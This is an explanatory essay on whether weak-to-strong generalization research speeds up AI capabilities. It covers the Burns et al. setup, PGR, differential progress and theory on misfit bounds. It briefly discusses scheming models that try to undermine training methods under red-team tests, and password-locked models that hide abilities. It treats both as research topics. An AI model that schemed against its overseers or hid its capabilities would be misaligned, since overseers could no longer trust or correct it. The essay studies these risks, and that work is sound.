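# Does weak-to-strong generalization research speed up AI capabilities?

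## What weak-to-strong training is and what it would mean to speed up AI

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a more capable AI model trains on the flawed answers of a less capable one and ends up better than the less capable model. Researchers at OpenAI named it in December 2023 and proposed it as a way to study how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. This problem belongs to alignment, the part of AI safety research concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. The worry is that the same methods could also make AI models more capable, or make capable models cheaper, and so bring forward the dangers that the research is supposed to reduce.

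Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network's internal numbers until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well across a very large body of text. The model acquires most of its general knowledge in this stage. The result, called a base model, continues text and does little else reliably. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples for a particular job. Each example has a label, which is the answer the model should give. If the job is to sort film reviews, each example is a review labeled "positive" or "negative". Researchers call a correct label "ground truth".

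For an assistant's most important tasks, labels come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers fit a second model (the reward model) to those comparisons, then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method needs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future system that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run, so they would be weak supervisors of such a system.

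### The three-step setup

Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to study, so they studied an analogous problem with a small model in place of the human. The following procedure applies to any task with a dataset and a score.

1. Make the weak supervisor. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels, then have it label examples that it did not train on. For the language tasks, the researchers split each dataset in half, trained the small model on one half and used its predictions on the other half as the weak labels. These labels are probabilities, so an example can carry the label "70% likely to be correct".
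2. Train the strong student. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels alone.
3. Train the ceiling model. Fine-tune another copy of the same large model on correct labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, stands for the best that the large model can do on the task.

The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The tasks came from 22 language datasets converted to two-way classification, chess puzzles where the model must find the best move, and the human preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

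Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student score − weak supervisor score) / (strong ceiling score − weak supervisor score)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the ceiling model 90% and the student 84%. The student has closed 24 points of the 30-point gap, so PGR is 24/30, or 0.8. PGR would be 0 if the student matched its supervisor at 60%, 1 if it reached 90%, and negative if it fell below 60%. These numbers are invented, but they are close to an example Collin Burns gave in a talk, also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which a supervisor with roughly 60% accuracy produced a student with over 80%.

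Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gain. With a supervisor at 88%, a ceiling at 90% and a student at 89.6%, PGR is again 0.8, though the student is only 1.6 points better than its supervisor. The ceiling matters more for capabilities. The ceiling model trains on correct labels, so a student with a PGR of 1 matches a model that anyone with those labels could have trained. Where correct labels are plentiful, weak-to-strong training might save money on labelling, but it would not normally give a better model. The worry about capabilities is stronger where correct labels are scarce or do not exist, but nobody can compute PGR on those tasks because nobody can train the ceiling model.

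Training pushes the student to match the weak labels, mistakes included, so one would expect it to copy its supervisor's mistakes rather than outperform it. The hope that it will do better rests on pretraining. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the post that announced the paper, says there is no need to teach strong models new tasks from scratch, only to "elicit their latent knowledge". On this view, the weak labels mostly indicate which task the developers want done. If a large model has already learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, even fairly noisy labels may be enough to show that this is the distinction the developers want. This depends on the kind of errors in the labels. Random errors have no pattern to learn and tend to cancel out, but a supervisor that mislabels, say, every long review gives the student a simple rule to copy.

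### Why the researchers expected it to help alignment

Burns and colleagues wanted to elicit a superhuman model's judgement. A model that can write intricate code can presumably also tell whether the code follows the user's instructions. They also list judgements about whether a behaviour endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether an action follows an instruction faithfully, and whether a program contains a security hole or a backdoor. If imperfect human labels could elicit such judgements, developers could use them to build a reward model or a safety classifier for training other systems. Failing that, people could use the model as an oracle, asking it one question at a time.

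This was one part of a larger plan that the paper takes from Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, two of its co-authors. Developers first build a model that can automate machine learning research, especially alignment research. They align it well enough to trust it with that work, test whether they succeeded, and then use a large amount of computing power to have it work out how to align much smarter systems. Weak-to-strong training is a candidate method for aligning the first model. Its effects on alignment and on capabilities are hard to separate, because a model that can do alignment research can, as the plan describes it, also do machine learning research generally. A method that makes the model dependable at one probably helps with the other.

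The plan depends on assumptions that the researchers state but do not claim to have established. They assume, among other things, that base models will not be deceptive to begin with, that whatever concept the weak labels elicit will survive further training against it, and that the gap between supervisor and student will be moderate, perhaps four orders of magnitude of effective computing power. They also give two reasons the small-model experiments may make the method look better than it is. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans would say, which would make human errors easier to copy than a small model's errors are today. Current models have also read a great deal of human-level work in pretraining, but no text shows superhuman performance in the same way. If elicitation does get harder past the human level, the safety benefit shrinks, and so does any boost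 to capabilities that depends on the same effect.

### Eliciting ability, creating it, and making it cheaper

"Speeding up capabilities" covers several different things, and an argument about one of them often does not carry over to the others.

One is eliciting ability that a model already has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but could not include a French-English dictionary. To study the difference, Greenblatt and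 colleagues trained models to perform well only when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning that restores the good answers without the password is a very clear case of elicitation, because the experimenters know the model already had the ability. Weak-to-strong research uses a somewhat looser notion, under which an ability counts as latent if a modest amount of fine-tuning can bring it out.

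Training creates new ability when it lets a model do things that no reasonable prompt or modest fine-tuning could have got out of it before. For this reason, Greenblatt and colleagues separate very large fine-tuning runs that teach a model new skills from elicitation.

In practice the line between eliciting and creating a capability is blurry. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove that weak labels can elicit what pretraining left in a simplified two-layer network. But their strong network starts out with only a small region of its input space that contains the relevant feature, and the weak labels let it find the exact direction within that region. Awano and Suzuki reasonably call this elicitation, though one could also say that the network learned the last part of the task. Safety evaluators face the same problem when, before a model's release,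 they try to find the most it can do. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), there will always be some further way to raise a model's score on a task, so evaluators have no clear point at which to stop.

Eliciting an ability a model already has should count as speeding up AI for most purposes, because customers and attackers can only use what a model actually does. The exception is an ability that the developer would have drawn out just as soon by ordinary means, such as paying for correct labels.

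The remaining possibility is that the method adds no ability of either kind and only reduces the labels, computing power or staff time needed. This may not be the mildest case, because developers can use what they save for more training, and lower requirements let more organisations build a given model. Awano and Suzuki analyse a network that shows this sort of saving, since the number of training steps the student needs depends on the size of the small region and not on the size of the whole input space. However, the result assumes a weak supervisor that is already accurate on the task, and in their analysis training that supervisor takes more steps than training the student.

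Weak-to-strong methods might produce such gains in three ways. Developers could use small, cheap models instead of human annotators or expensive models to write the labels or training data for large ones. They could train a model on its own imperfect answers, with some filter or weighting that lets it improve on them. Or they could bootstrap reasoning, in which a model writes worked solutions, an imperfect check picks the better ones, the next version trains on those, and the cycle repeats. Burns and colleagues tested a procedure related to the last one, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for one larger still.

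### What would count against the research

Research that speeds up capabilities may still be worthwhile if it speeds up safety more. This comparison draws on the idea of differential progress, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2002 he proposed speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it, as an alternative to slowing all technology. *Differential progress*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, extends the proposal to progress of any kind. In AI this usually means advancing safety faster than the capabilities that make safety necessary. A method that brings safety techniques forward by two years and dangerous capabilities by one meets this standard. If it brings both forward by one year, the world is no better prepared and reaches the danger sooner.

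*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives researchers a way to check whether safety work also advances capabilities. A method that improves a model's score on a safety metric may leave its general abilities unchanged or raise them too. The paper calls an increase in general abilities a capabilities externality. Its example is truthfulness, which a researcher can improve by making a model more honest or by making it more accurate, and accuracy is a matter of general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that capability has mixed effects on safety, not that it is bad in itself. They therefore ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both safety and general abilities, and to show that the balance between the two has improved.

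Weak-to-strong research doesn't fit this test neatly, because its usual measure of success is itself accuracy. Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, four of which test ethical judgement. Most of the others test abilities such as reading comprehension, common sense and answering science questions, and their chess task tests only skill. A higher PGR on these tasks shows that weak labels can bring out ability, but not whether they bring out honesty or caution equally well.

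The counterfactual impact of a piece of work is the difference between the world with it and the world without it. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured man but damages his spine. The paramedics would have saved him without the injury. The article adds that in crowded fields someone else would probably have done the work soon afterwards. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a post on the history of science, applies the same reasoning to research, where a finding that others were about to make has little counterfactual impact, however important it is.

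Training on unreliable labels is much older than 2023. Burns and colleagues describe their problem as a special type of weakly supervised learning, and one of their techniques closely follows a method from 2004. Anyone who blames weak-to-strong research for cheaper training therefore has to argue that developers would not have found the same methods as soon, or at all, from the older work. If they would have found them a year later, the research is responsible only for that year of earlier use. The same reasoning applies to safety benefits if alignment researchers would have found the techniques another way.

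The question is whether weak-to-strong research helps safety more than it helps capabilities, compared with what would have happened without it. A full answer would need estimates of the state of safety and the state of capabilities, each with and without the research. Experiments provide evidence only about the world where the research took place, so the estimates without it have to be inferred.

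## The arguments for and against a capabilities boost, and who has made them

Few people have addressed this trade-off for weak-to-strong research specifically. Most of the debate is about alignment research in general or RLHF, and some of it predates the December 2023 paper. Many of the arguments therefore apply to weak-to-strong training only by extension, and some fit it badly.

### What the researchers and their readers have said

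Burns and colleagues justify their setup partly on the grounds that success "will be practically useful even before we develop superhuman models". If developers could align GPT-4 with only weak human supervision, or with a GPT-3-level model as supervisor, aligning today's models would become more convenient. In an appendix, they set a milestone of getting GPT-4 to follow instructions well using only GPT-3-level supervision. They expect that strong alignment with no humans involved would make the work much simpler and cheaper. Following instructions is also much of what turns a base model into a product, so reaching this milestone would make commercial assistants cheaper to build.

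Burns and colleagues have another reason to want practical results. They have no superhuman model to align, so they can't check their progress directly. If their findings never helped with today's models, they would take that as evidence that they were on the wrong track. But they also warn that empirical alignment research often goes wrong by putting usefulness today ahead of designing experiments that resemble the future problem and finding methods that will keep working on much stronger models. They are concerned about wasted safety effort rather than faster AI progress, though a researcher who followed the warning would probably produce fewer methods that firms could use straight away.

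A capabilities boost would matter to Burns and colleagues' plan because they assume that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, will be gradual. They assume that somewhat superhuman models will be around long enough for people to use them to finish the work on alignment before AI starts rapidly improving itself or causes a catastrophe. If weak-to-strong methods also help developers build stronger models sooner, they shorten the period the plan relies on. Burns and colleagues list making their assumptions true among the things researchers should work on.

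Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, has discussed the trade-off several times. Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast on AI safety research, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, in July 2023, five months before the paper. Leike divided the tasks he wanted to hand to AI into ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing and running experiments, and work specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve human oversight. He expected the machine learning field to automate the engineering whatever his team did, and saw his team's job as automating the alignment work. He also said that making a system smart enough to do research and aligning it to do research were "very intimately linked", but he was not working on making systems smart enough because many others were. He thought a fast takeoff was "reasonably likely" and wanted to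 be prepared for it.

Weak-to-strong training doesn't fit neatly on either side of Leike's division, because its purpose is alignment but an engineer who only wanted a more accurate model could use it unchanged. In his blog post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike describes the goal as eliciting the strong model's capabilities as if people could train it on ground truth. His example is getting a model to tell the truth about difficult questions that people cannot answer. The EA Forum critique *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* also attributes to him the view that alignment and capabilities research are not always a dichotomy.

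The paper's readers mostly discussed questions other than whether the research speeds up capabilities. The comments on the forum post where Burns and colleagues presented it don't mention a speed-up. One reader there doubted the analogy with superintelligence. He argued that if people are labelling behaviour they don't understand, they would do better to stop and instruct the model to do a good job and not hurt anyone. Others suggested better training methods, such as letting the student run experiments to learn how its teacher makes mistakes. sevdeawesome's *A Review of Weak to Strong Generalization* lists reasons for optimism and pessimism about the approach but doesn't mention a speed-up either. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique?* discusses whether it is a method or a model of the oversight problem for testing methods. If it is only a model of the problem, any boost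 to capabilities comes from the methods that researchers develop with it.

This silence may reflect how few people work on the topic. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has 2 to 20 full-time researchers. It may also reflect a general tolerance of work that advances both safety and capabilities. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed with the statement that people should not do alignment research if it has some probability of also advancing capabilities. This doesn't show that they would accept a large boost, since almost any useful research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities. They also had an interest in disagreeing, because the statement would rule out much of their own field's work.

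### Better training where good labels are scarce

The most direct argument for a boost runs as follows.

1. Weak-to-strong training can raise a model's accuracy on any task where the model knows more than whoever labels the data.
2. For many of the tasks that developers most want models to do, reliable labels are scarce.
3. Developers will use a method that gets good results from unreliable labels.

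So research that improves weak-to-strong training makes AI models more capable.

Burns and colleagues provide much of the support for premise 1 by listing as an advantage that researchers can study their setup on "any task of interest". More support comes from *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, a post by Ansh that three researchers associated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, helped draft. For cases where the model is not scheming, that is, not secretly working against its overseers, Ansh proposes testing these methods by hiding the correct labels for some domain and then going "no-holds-barred on trying to get maximal performance". An outsider watching such an experiment could not tell whether the people running it cared about safety or only about performance.

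*What just happened?*, a recent essay, supports premise 2. Its writer joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and now thinks that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up AI. The writer expects that grading tasks whose results nobody can currently verify may be "the next big capabilities bottleneck". The passage is about scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge the work of other AI systems, not weak-to-strong training. But Ansh treats the two as approaches to the same problem. Scalable oversight improves the labels, and weak-to-strong training improves what the student learns from them. If bad labels are a bottleneck, both should help.

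A defender can reply that the method isn't good enough yet for anyone to want it. On OpenAI's reward-modelling data, the task in the paper closest to how firms train assistants, ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered only about 10% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Burns and colleagues describe their methods as proofs of concept and do not recommend deploying them. This is a fair point about 2023, but a method too poor for firms is probably too poor for safety as well, so the reply doesn't address what happens if the research succeeds.

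Premise 3 is weaker than it looks. sevdeawesome points out that using the method on a real problem without correct answers takes a "leap of faith", because nobody can check whether the strong model's answers are true. Developers could not measure the improvement directly either, and would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether code runs or customers keep paying. Where that evidence is good, they can train on it and need weak labels less.

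Experiments can test premise 1 by comparing a student trained on weak labels with the best model a firm could get for the same money by other means, on tasks that firms care about. Beating the weak supervisor is a much lower bar. Premise 2 is harder to test from outside, because it depends on what limits training inside a few companies.

### Simpler methods spread to more developers

A method can also speed up AI without making any single model better. *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on a simpler alternative to RLHF, contains an unusually frank account of how this might happen. The researchers filled in a questionnaire about the balance between safety and capabilities, which is the kind of self-examination that Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for. When asked how the work improves safety more than capabilities, they answered that they had measured a significant improvement on safety benchmarks and no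 significant change in capabilities. When asked how it might hasten general capabilities, they gave an argument with these premises:

1. RLHF is hard to do, and this has perhaps kept it within large AI laboratories.
2. The new method is much easier.
3. If more developers can make usable chatbots, hype and investment will grow.

They concluded that methods like theirs risk accelerating investment and research in advanced AI.

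These two answers are compatible, because a benchmark measures what one model can do, and the danger they describe is that many more people will be able to build such a model. If a developer runs capability tests before and after using a method and finds no difference, they have ruled out only part of the problem. The argument applies to weak-to-strong training to the extent that the method replaces expensive human labels with cheap ones.

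The argument's weak point is premise 1, which is qualified with "perhaps." If large laboratories lead because they have more computing power, a simpler fine-tuning method changes little. One could test this by checking whether small developers without human preference data have caught up in usability since cheap labels became available. The worry is also mainly about how quickly AI spreads, and much less about how soon the leading firms reach more dangerous abilities.

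### The capability gain may come before the safety gain

Some critics accept that a method could help with both safety and capabilities, and object to the order in which the benefits arrive.

1. Firms can use weak-to-strong training on current models, which are not trying to defeat it.
2. The main safety benefit depends on the method working on models much more capable than their supervisors, which may include models that are trying to defeat it.
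3. A method can work on current models and fail on those later ones.

The capability gain therefore comes sooner and is more certain than the safety gain. *What just happened?* makes this argument about scalable oversight, predicting that most of the work will be good enough to create important training data for current models but not good enough to oversee significantly more capable ones. It gives no evidence for the prediction, which is a judgement about how research in this area usually goes.

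Ansh's post gives some reason to think premise 3 is true for weak-to-strong training in particular. He describes a test for the case where the strong model is scheming. A red team makes copies of the model that try to undermine the training method, and the method's developers have to show that it still works on those copies. He thinks this test is probably too harsh on many weak-to-strong methods, but finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that such methods work on scheming models. A commenter on the post expects that some scalable oversight methods will look good on this kind of test, but that no weak-to-strong method will. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* classes weak-to-strong research as aimed at the average case rather than the worst case.

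Ansh does not regard this as fatal, and there is a good reason to agree with him. The plan in the paper needs a method that works once, on a moderately superhuman model whose base version has no long-term goals and so no motive to deceive anyone, rather than on arbitrarily capable or hostile systems. If the model fits that description, today's setting is not so far from the one that matters, and a method that is useful now has a decent chance of being useful on that model.

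Ansh suggests training AI on hard domains where people can check the answers, such as cryptography, and hoping that what it learns carries over to safety research. He thinks this is likely to be easier than getting a model to learn from supervisors who can't judge the work, and that developers may need that kind of learning only after transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale). If he is right, weak-to-strong methods are less urgent for safety than the 2023 paper suggests, but any effect they have on capabilities still happens now.

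Two measurements are relevant to premise 3: whether weak labels bring out honesty or caution as readily as they bring out skill, and how the performance gap recovered changes as the student becomes more capable relative to its supervisor. Neither involves a scheming model, so they can show that the safety gain is missing but not that it will last.

### Weak labels only draw out what the model knows

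Against the idea of a boost, the obvious defence is that the method adds nothing new.

1. Weak-to-strong training elicits knowledge that the strong model gained in pretraining, and teaches it nothing.
2. Developers can elicit that knowledge by other means.

So the method does not make the most capable models any more capable.

Burns and colleagues assert something like premise 1, though as a reason to expect the method to work, not as an answer to critics. sevdeawesome also finds it plausible, writing in a review that, in the worst case, the strong model has already seen the answers in pretraining and the weak labels only make the right concept more prominent. To test this, sevdeawesome suggests training a small supervisor from scratch on correct labels, then training a much larger model on its predictions. If the larger model still beat its supervisor, with no pretrained knowledge to draw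 on, elicitation could not be the explanation.

Even if premise 1 is true, the conclusion depends on premise 2, which conflicts with the reason for doing the research. Leike wants to match the results of training on correct labels in cases where nobody has correct labels. If developers can get the same results by prompting or by paying for better labels, they don't need weak-to-strong training for alignment on those tasks. If they can't, the method lets them use model abilities they otherwise couldn't.

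A narrower version of the defence avoids this problem. The method might elicit judgements that matter for safety, such as whether some code contains a backdoor, more readily than skills that matter for performance, such as writing the code. A firm would then get a model that is better at checking code but not at writing it. Nobody in this debate seems to have argued for this in detail, and a model that checks code well is itself useful for training models to write it. Still, this version is the most worth testing, and researchers could do so by comparing weak-to-strong training with ordinary prompting on both kinds of task.

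### Others would develop it anyway

People often defend dual-use safety work on the grounds that it makes little difference to capabilities.

1. Large and well-funded teams are already trying to make AI more capable.
2. Those teams have every reason to look for ways of training on unreliable labels.
3. They would find the same methods at about the same time without help from safety researchers.

The research would then cause almost none of whatever speed-up follows.

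Leike has made the argument about AI that can do research, though not about weak-to-strong training. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of its interview with him, he doesn't want to produce models that can do machine learning research, but he thinks they are coming "whether we like it or not" and wants people to use them for safety at least as much as for capabilities. The small size of the weak-to-strong field gives the argument some support there, since even 20 people would be very few compared with the number who work on training methods at AI companies.

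*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects this reasoning for AI research generally. It allows that speeding up progress towards highly capable AI might sometimes be necessary, but argues that this requires much stronger evidence than people commonly assume. *What just happened?* adds that when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the people most likely to have released something similar were also researchers who said they were motivated by alignment and told themselves that someone else would do it. If each of several groups goes ahead because the others will, premise 3 can be true of every group even though together they caused the speed-up. *What just happened?* recommends that researchers decide as though they were choosing for a much wider group than themselves.

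If firms would have found the method anyway, the safety benefit of the research is also smaller, since safety researchers could have used the method once firms had found it. A defender therefore needs a reason to think the research advances safety more than capabilities. One might be that safety researchers test things firms would neglect, such as whether the student copies its supervisor's mistakes or what happens when the supervisor is much weaker. It's also hard to believe both that a neglected topic offers quick progress and that capable, well-paid people have already found everything useful in it.

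Premise 3 is a historical claim, and the relevant evidence is when firms adopted related methods and whether those methods came from weak-to-strong research or from older research on unreliable labels.

### The smaller field gains more

Leike gave a different defence when Filan asked about the gap between a human-level automated researcher and superintelligence. He raised the objection himself: a model that could take over much of alignment research could also do research on making AI more capable. He first gave some practical reasons why this would not immediately run away. Developers train large new models over several months and can use the existing system in the meantime, and nobody knows how many easy gains in efficiency remain. He then argued from the size of the two fields:

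1. Far more people work on making AI more capable than on alignment.
2. Automating research tasks would benefit both groups equally.

So alignment would gain more, because it is the smaller field.

Whether Leike's conclusion follows depends on whether "equally" means adding the same amount of labour to each field or multiplying each field's labour by the same factor. Suppose there are 1,000 capabilities researchers and 50 alignment researchers. If each field receives automated labour equal to 500 people, capabilities research has one and a half times as much labour as before and alignment research has eleven times as much, so the conclusion follows easily. But if automation doubles what each person can do, the fields have the equivalent of 2,000 and 100 people, and capabilities research is still twenty times as large. These numbers are invented, but the same distinction applies to any two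 fields of different sizes.

Automated researchers run on computing power, so firms decide how much labour each field receives. At the time of the interview, OpenAI had committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to Leike's team over four years. That is a large share for a small field, and it supports the version of the argument in which labour is added. A better training method is more like a multiplier, because everyone who trains models can use it and those who train the most models gain the most. The argument therefore fits weak-to-strong research only to the extent that the research helps produce automated alignment researchers, and only if firms put them to work on alignment.

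Faster research also doesn't help with everything that safety requires. Passing laws, negotiating agreements between countries, and doing experiments that can't start until earlier ones have finished all take calendar time. If AI arrives sooner, there is less time for this work, however many automated researchers there are.

Premise 2 is the one to check. Outsiders could partly check it if companies published what share of their automated research labour and computing power goes to alignment.

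### Gains now prevent a jump later

An "overhang" is a store of possible progress that nobody has used yet. Some people argue that using it up early is safer.

1. Current models have useful abilities that nobody has yet brought out.
2. Someone will eventually bring them out, and the longer this takes, the more sudden the change will be.
3. Society handles gradual change better than sudden change.

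Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, has defended it partly on the grounds that a method that elicits more from current models may be good for safety even though it speeds up AI in the short term. His argument seems to fit weak-to-strong training well, since that is a method of elicitation, but he did not make the argument about weak-to-strong training himself.

Conjecture rejects both overhang arguments and the claim that others would do the work anyway. *What just happened?* gives the fullest criticism of overhang arguments. It starts from the premise that things take time, so doing them earlier usually lets people do more later. An overhang argument therefore needs some other limit, such as the supply of chips, that will hold progress back after the easy gains are gone. *What just happened?* objects that people in AI safety have argued for speeding up algorithms, investment and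 elicitation in turn, each time assuming that something else will be the limit, and that no limit remains once they have found reasons to speed up everything.

This is a strong objection to using the argument as a general excuse, but it doesn't settle any particular case. Eliciting an ability two years early could still do little to bring forward the next generation of models, while giving people two years to prepare for that ability. Whether this applies to weak-to-strong training depends mostly on premise 1, which experiments can test by measuring how much more weak labels get out of a model than ordinary elicitation does. If they get very little more, there is no overhang to use up and no boost to worry about. If they get a lot more, the defence that developers could elicit the same knowledge by other means is wrong. People who defend the research therefore can't consistently claim, for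 the same ability, both that it uses up an overhang and that developers could elicit the knowledge anyway.

### Firms adopt safety methods that are useful to them

The last defence accepts the boost and treats it as necessary.

1. AI companies compete with one another.
2. A company that makes its model safer at a large cost in performance will lose customers to others.
3. Companies will therefore adopt a safety method widely only if it costs little or improves the product.

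Any gain in safety then comes with some gain in capabilities. Alignment researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the loss of performance or extra cost that comes with making a model safe. Leike told Filan that a chatbot which was more aligned but seemed much less capable "would have a hard time competing in the market". *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputes the old expectation that making AI safe must involve such a tax. Both are about alignment in general. Burns and colleagues call for usefulness today as evidence that the research is on the right track, not as a way to persuade companies.

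Adoption alone doesn't show that the argument succeeds, because a company can use the part of a method that improves performance and leave out the part that improves safety. With weak-to-strong training, a company could easily use weak labels to make a model better at coding and never use them to find out whether the model is honest. People also sometimes draw too much from the argument. A method has to add little burden for a company to adopt it, but it doesn't have to make the model better. The argument therefore justifies removing that burden but not improving capabilities further.

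Leike makes an exception for automated alignment researchers. He told Filan that such a system doesn't have to compete in the market and only has to be useful to the people who use it, so developers can accept a higher alignment tax. For example, they might train it on small separate steps that people can check, although training it on final results might make it more capable. The paper proposes weak-to-strong training for this same kind of system. If Leike is right, the research can serve its original purpose without producing methods that are good for business.

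Premise 3 can be tested against what companies have done, including whether they have kept safety measures that made their products worse or more expensive. The situation premise 1 describes may be changing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to coordinate on the pace of progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed. If they act on this, an unintended speed-up would matter more, because competition would be a weaker excuse for it and a limit on training larger models would not stop firms from using weak-to-strong methods to get more out of the models they already have.

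## Theory: what limits the gain from a weak teacher

If weak labels only draw out what a model already knows, weak-to-strong training can help a developer reach the limit that pretraining sets on the model's capabilities, but not exceed it. Several groups have proved theorems that bear on this idea, using models simple enough to analyse mathematically. They often call the weak supervisor the "teacher".

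### The student gains by failing to copy

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) treats pretraining and fine-tuning separately. Pretraining gives the model a representation, which turns each input into a list of numbers that capture the input's useful features. Fine-tuning then learns a simple function of those numbers, such as a weighted sum, without changing the representation. The strong model is stronger than the weak one because it has a better representation.

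The task is to predict a number, such as how well a molecule dissolves in water. A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the correct values. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's once training is over. Charikar and colleagues prove that

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12. The student's error is then at most 0.18. These are squared errors, not shares of questions answered wrongly. The theorem has three conditions besides the use of squared error:

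- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two of them is also one it can learn. Weighted sums satisfy this.
- The correct function is among those the student can learn.
- Training finds the function with the smallest misfit over all possible inputs, not just over a sample.

The proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point, with points further apart when their predictions differ more. The predictions the student can make fill a region of this space. The correct predictions lie inside the region, and the supervisor's usually lie outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. There, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise moving the student towards the truth would also bring it nearer the supervisor. In the triangle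 these three points form, the square of the longest side is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the other two. The longest side squared is the supervisor's error, and the other two squares are the student's error and the misfit.

If the student can learn any weighted sum, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the inequality becomes an equality. The supervisor's error of 0.30 then splits into 0.12 that the student cannot reproduce and therefore drops, and 0.18 that it can reproduce and therefore copies. A ceiling model trained on unlimited correct labels would have no error here, so the student has closed 0.12 of a 0.30 gap, a PGR of 0.4. A student flexible enough to match every weak label would have no misfit and gain nothing. For this reason, Charikar and colleagues ask how to find supervisors that strong models fit badly.

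They also prove a looser version for cases where the student can closely approximate the correct function but not represent it exactly, and sees only a sample of labels. This version adds error terms that shrink as the representation improves and the number of labels grows. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, including with cross-entropy, the standard measure of error for training classifiers and language models. It also relaxes the convexity condition by allowing the student to be an average of several strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

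The misfit bound could matter in practice because a developer can measure misfit without any correct labels. As sevdeawesome pointed out, one obstacle to using weak-to-strong training on real problems is that nobody can check the result. If the gain equals the misfit, a developer could estimate the improvement anyway. In experiments by Charikar and colleagues on synthetic data and three sets of molecules, the gain tracked the misfit closely. But when the model with the better representation labelled data for the one with the worse, the misfit measured how much the student had lost. A large misfit therefore indicates a large gain only if the student has the better representation, and a developer without correct labels cannot confirm that.

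The bound can also be somewhat too optimistic. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, supervisor error minus misfit was 0.90 for the best of eight supervisors, while the student's actual error was 1.07. The supervisor with the lowest predicted student error still produced the best student.

### Knowledge already in the strong model

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) treats the pretrained model as a mixture of "concepts", such as different personas, each with its own weight. Aligning the model means moving all the weight to the concept that developers want. The weak supervisor already uses the right concept but performs it badly. In the paper's example, Falcon-7B, a small language model told to talk like a pirate, is asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answers in pirate style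 but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The student should learn the style without the factual mistake.

In their mathematical version, each concept is a linear function of the input. They prove that a student fine-tuned directly on a biased supervisor's labels has an error of at least

(1/(1+η))² × supervisor's squared bias + (η/(1+η))² × original model's squared bias

plus a term that is never negative. Here η measures how strongly training holds the student near the original strong model. At η = 0 the student inherits all of the supervisor's bias, and at very high η it barely changes. Suppose η is 1, the supervisor's squared bias is 0.30 and the original model's is 0.50. The error is then at least 0.075 + 0.125 = 0.20, however many weak labels the developer collects.

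This result is compatible with the misfit bound. In the model of Somerstep and colleagues, the student can represent the supervisor's bias exactly. If nothing keeps the student close to the original model, it copies the bias in full, so there is no misfit and therefore no gain. The theories assume the supervisor makes different kinds of mistakes, and mathematics alone cannot determine which kind real supervisors make.

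Somerstep and colleagues propose refinement as a way around the floor. The developer puts some weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt, asks it to answer a new question in the same manner, and trains on its answers instead of the weak labels. Given other pirate-style examples, GPT-3.5 answered the Billy the Kid question as a pirate and named Paul Newman. In their analysis, the student's remaining error has two parts. One shrinks as the number of refined labels grows, and the other falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, though more slowly for weaker supervisors. Both can go to zero only because the researchers assume that the correct answer is a blend of concepts the strong model already has. The theorem therefore shows that weak labels can be enough to find the right concept in the model, but not that they can add a concept it lacks.

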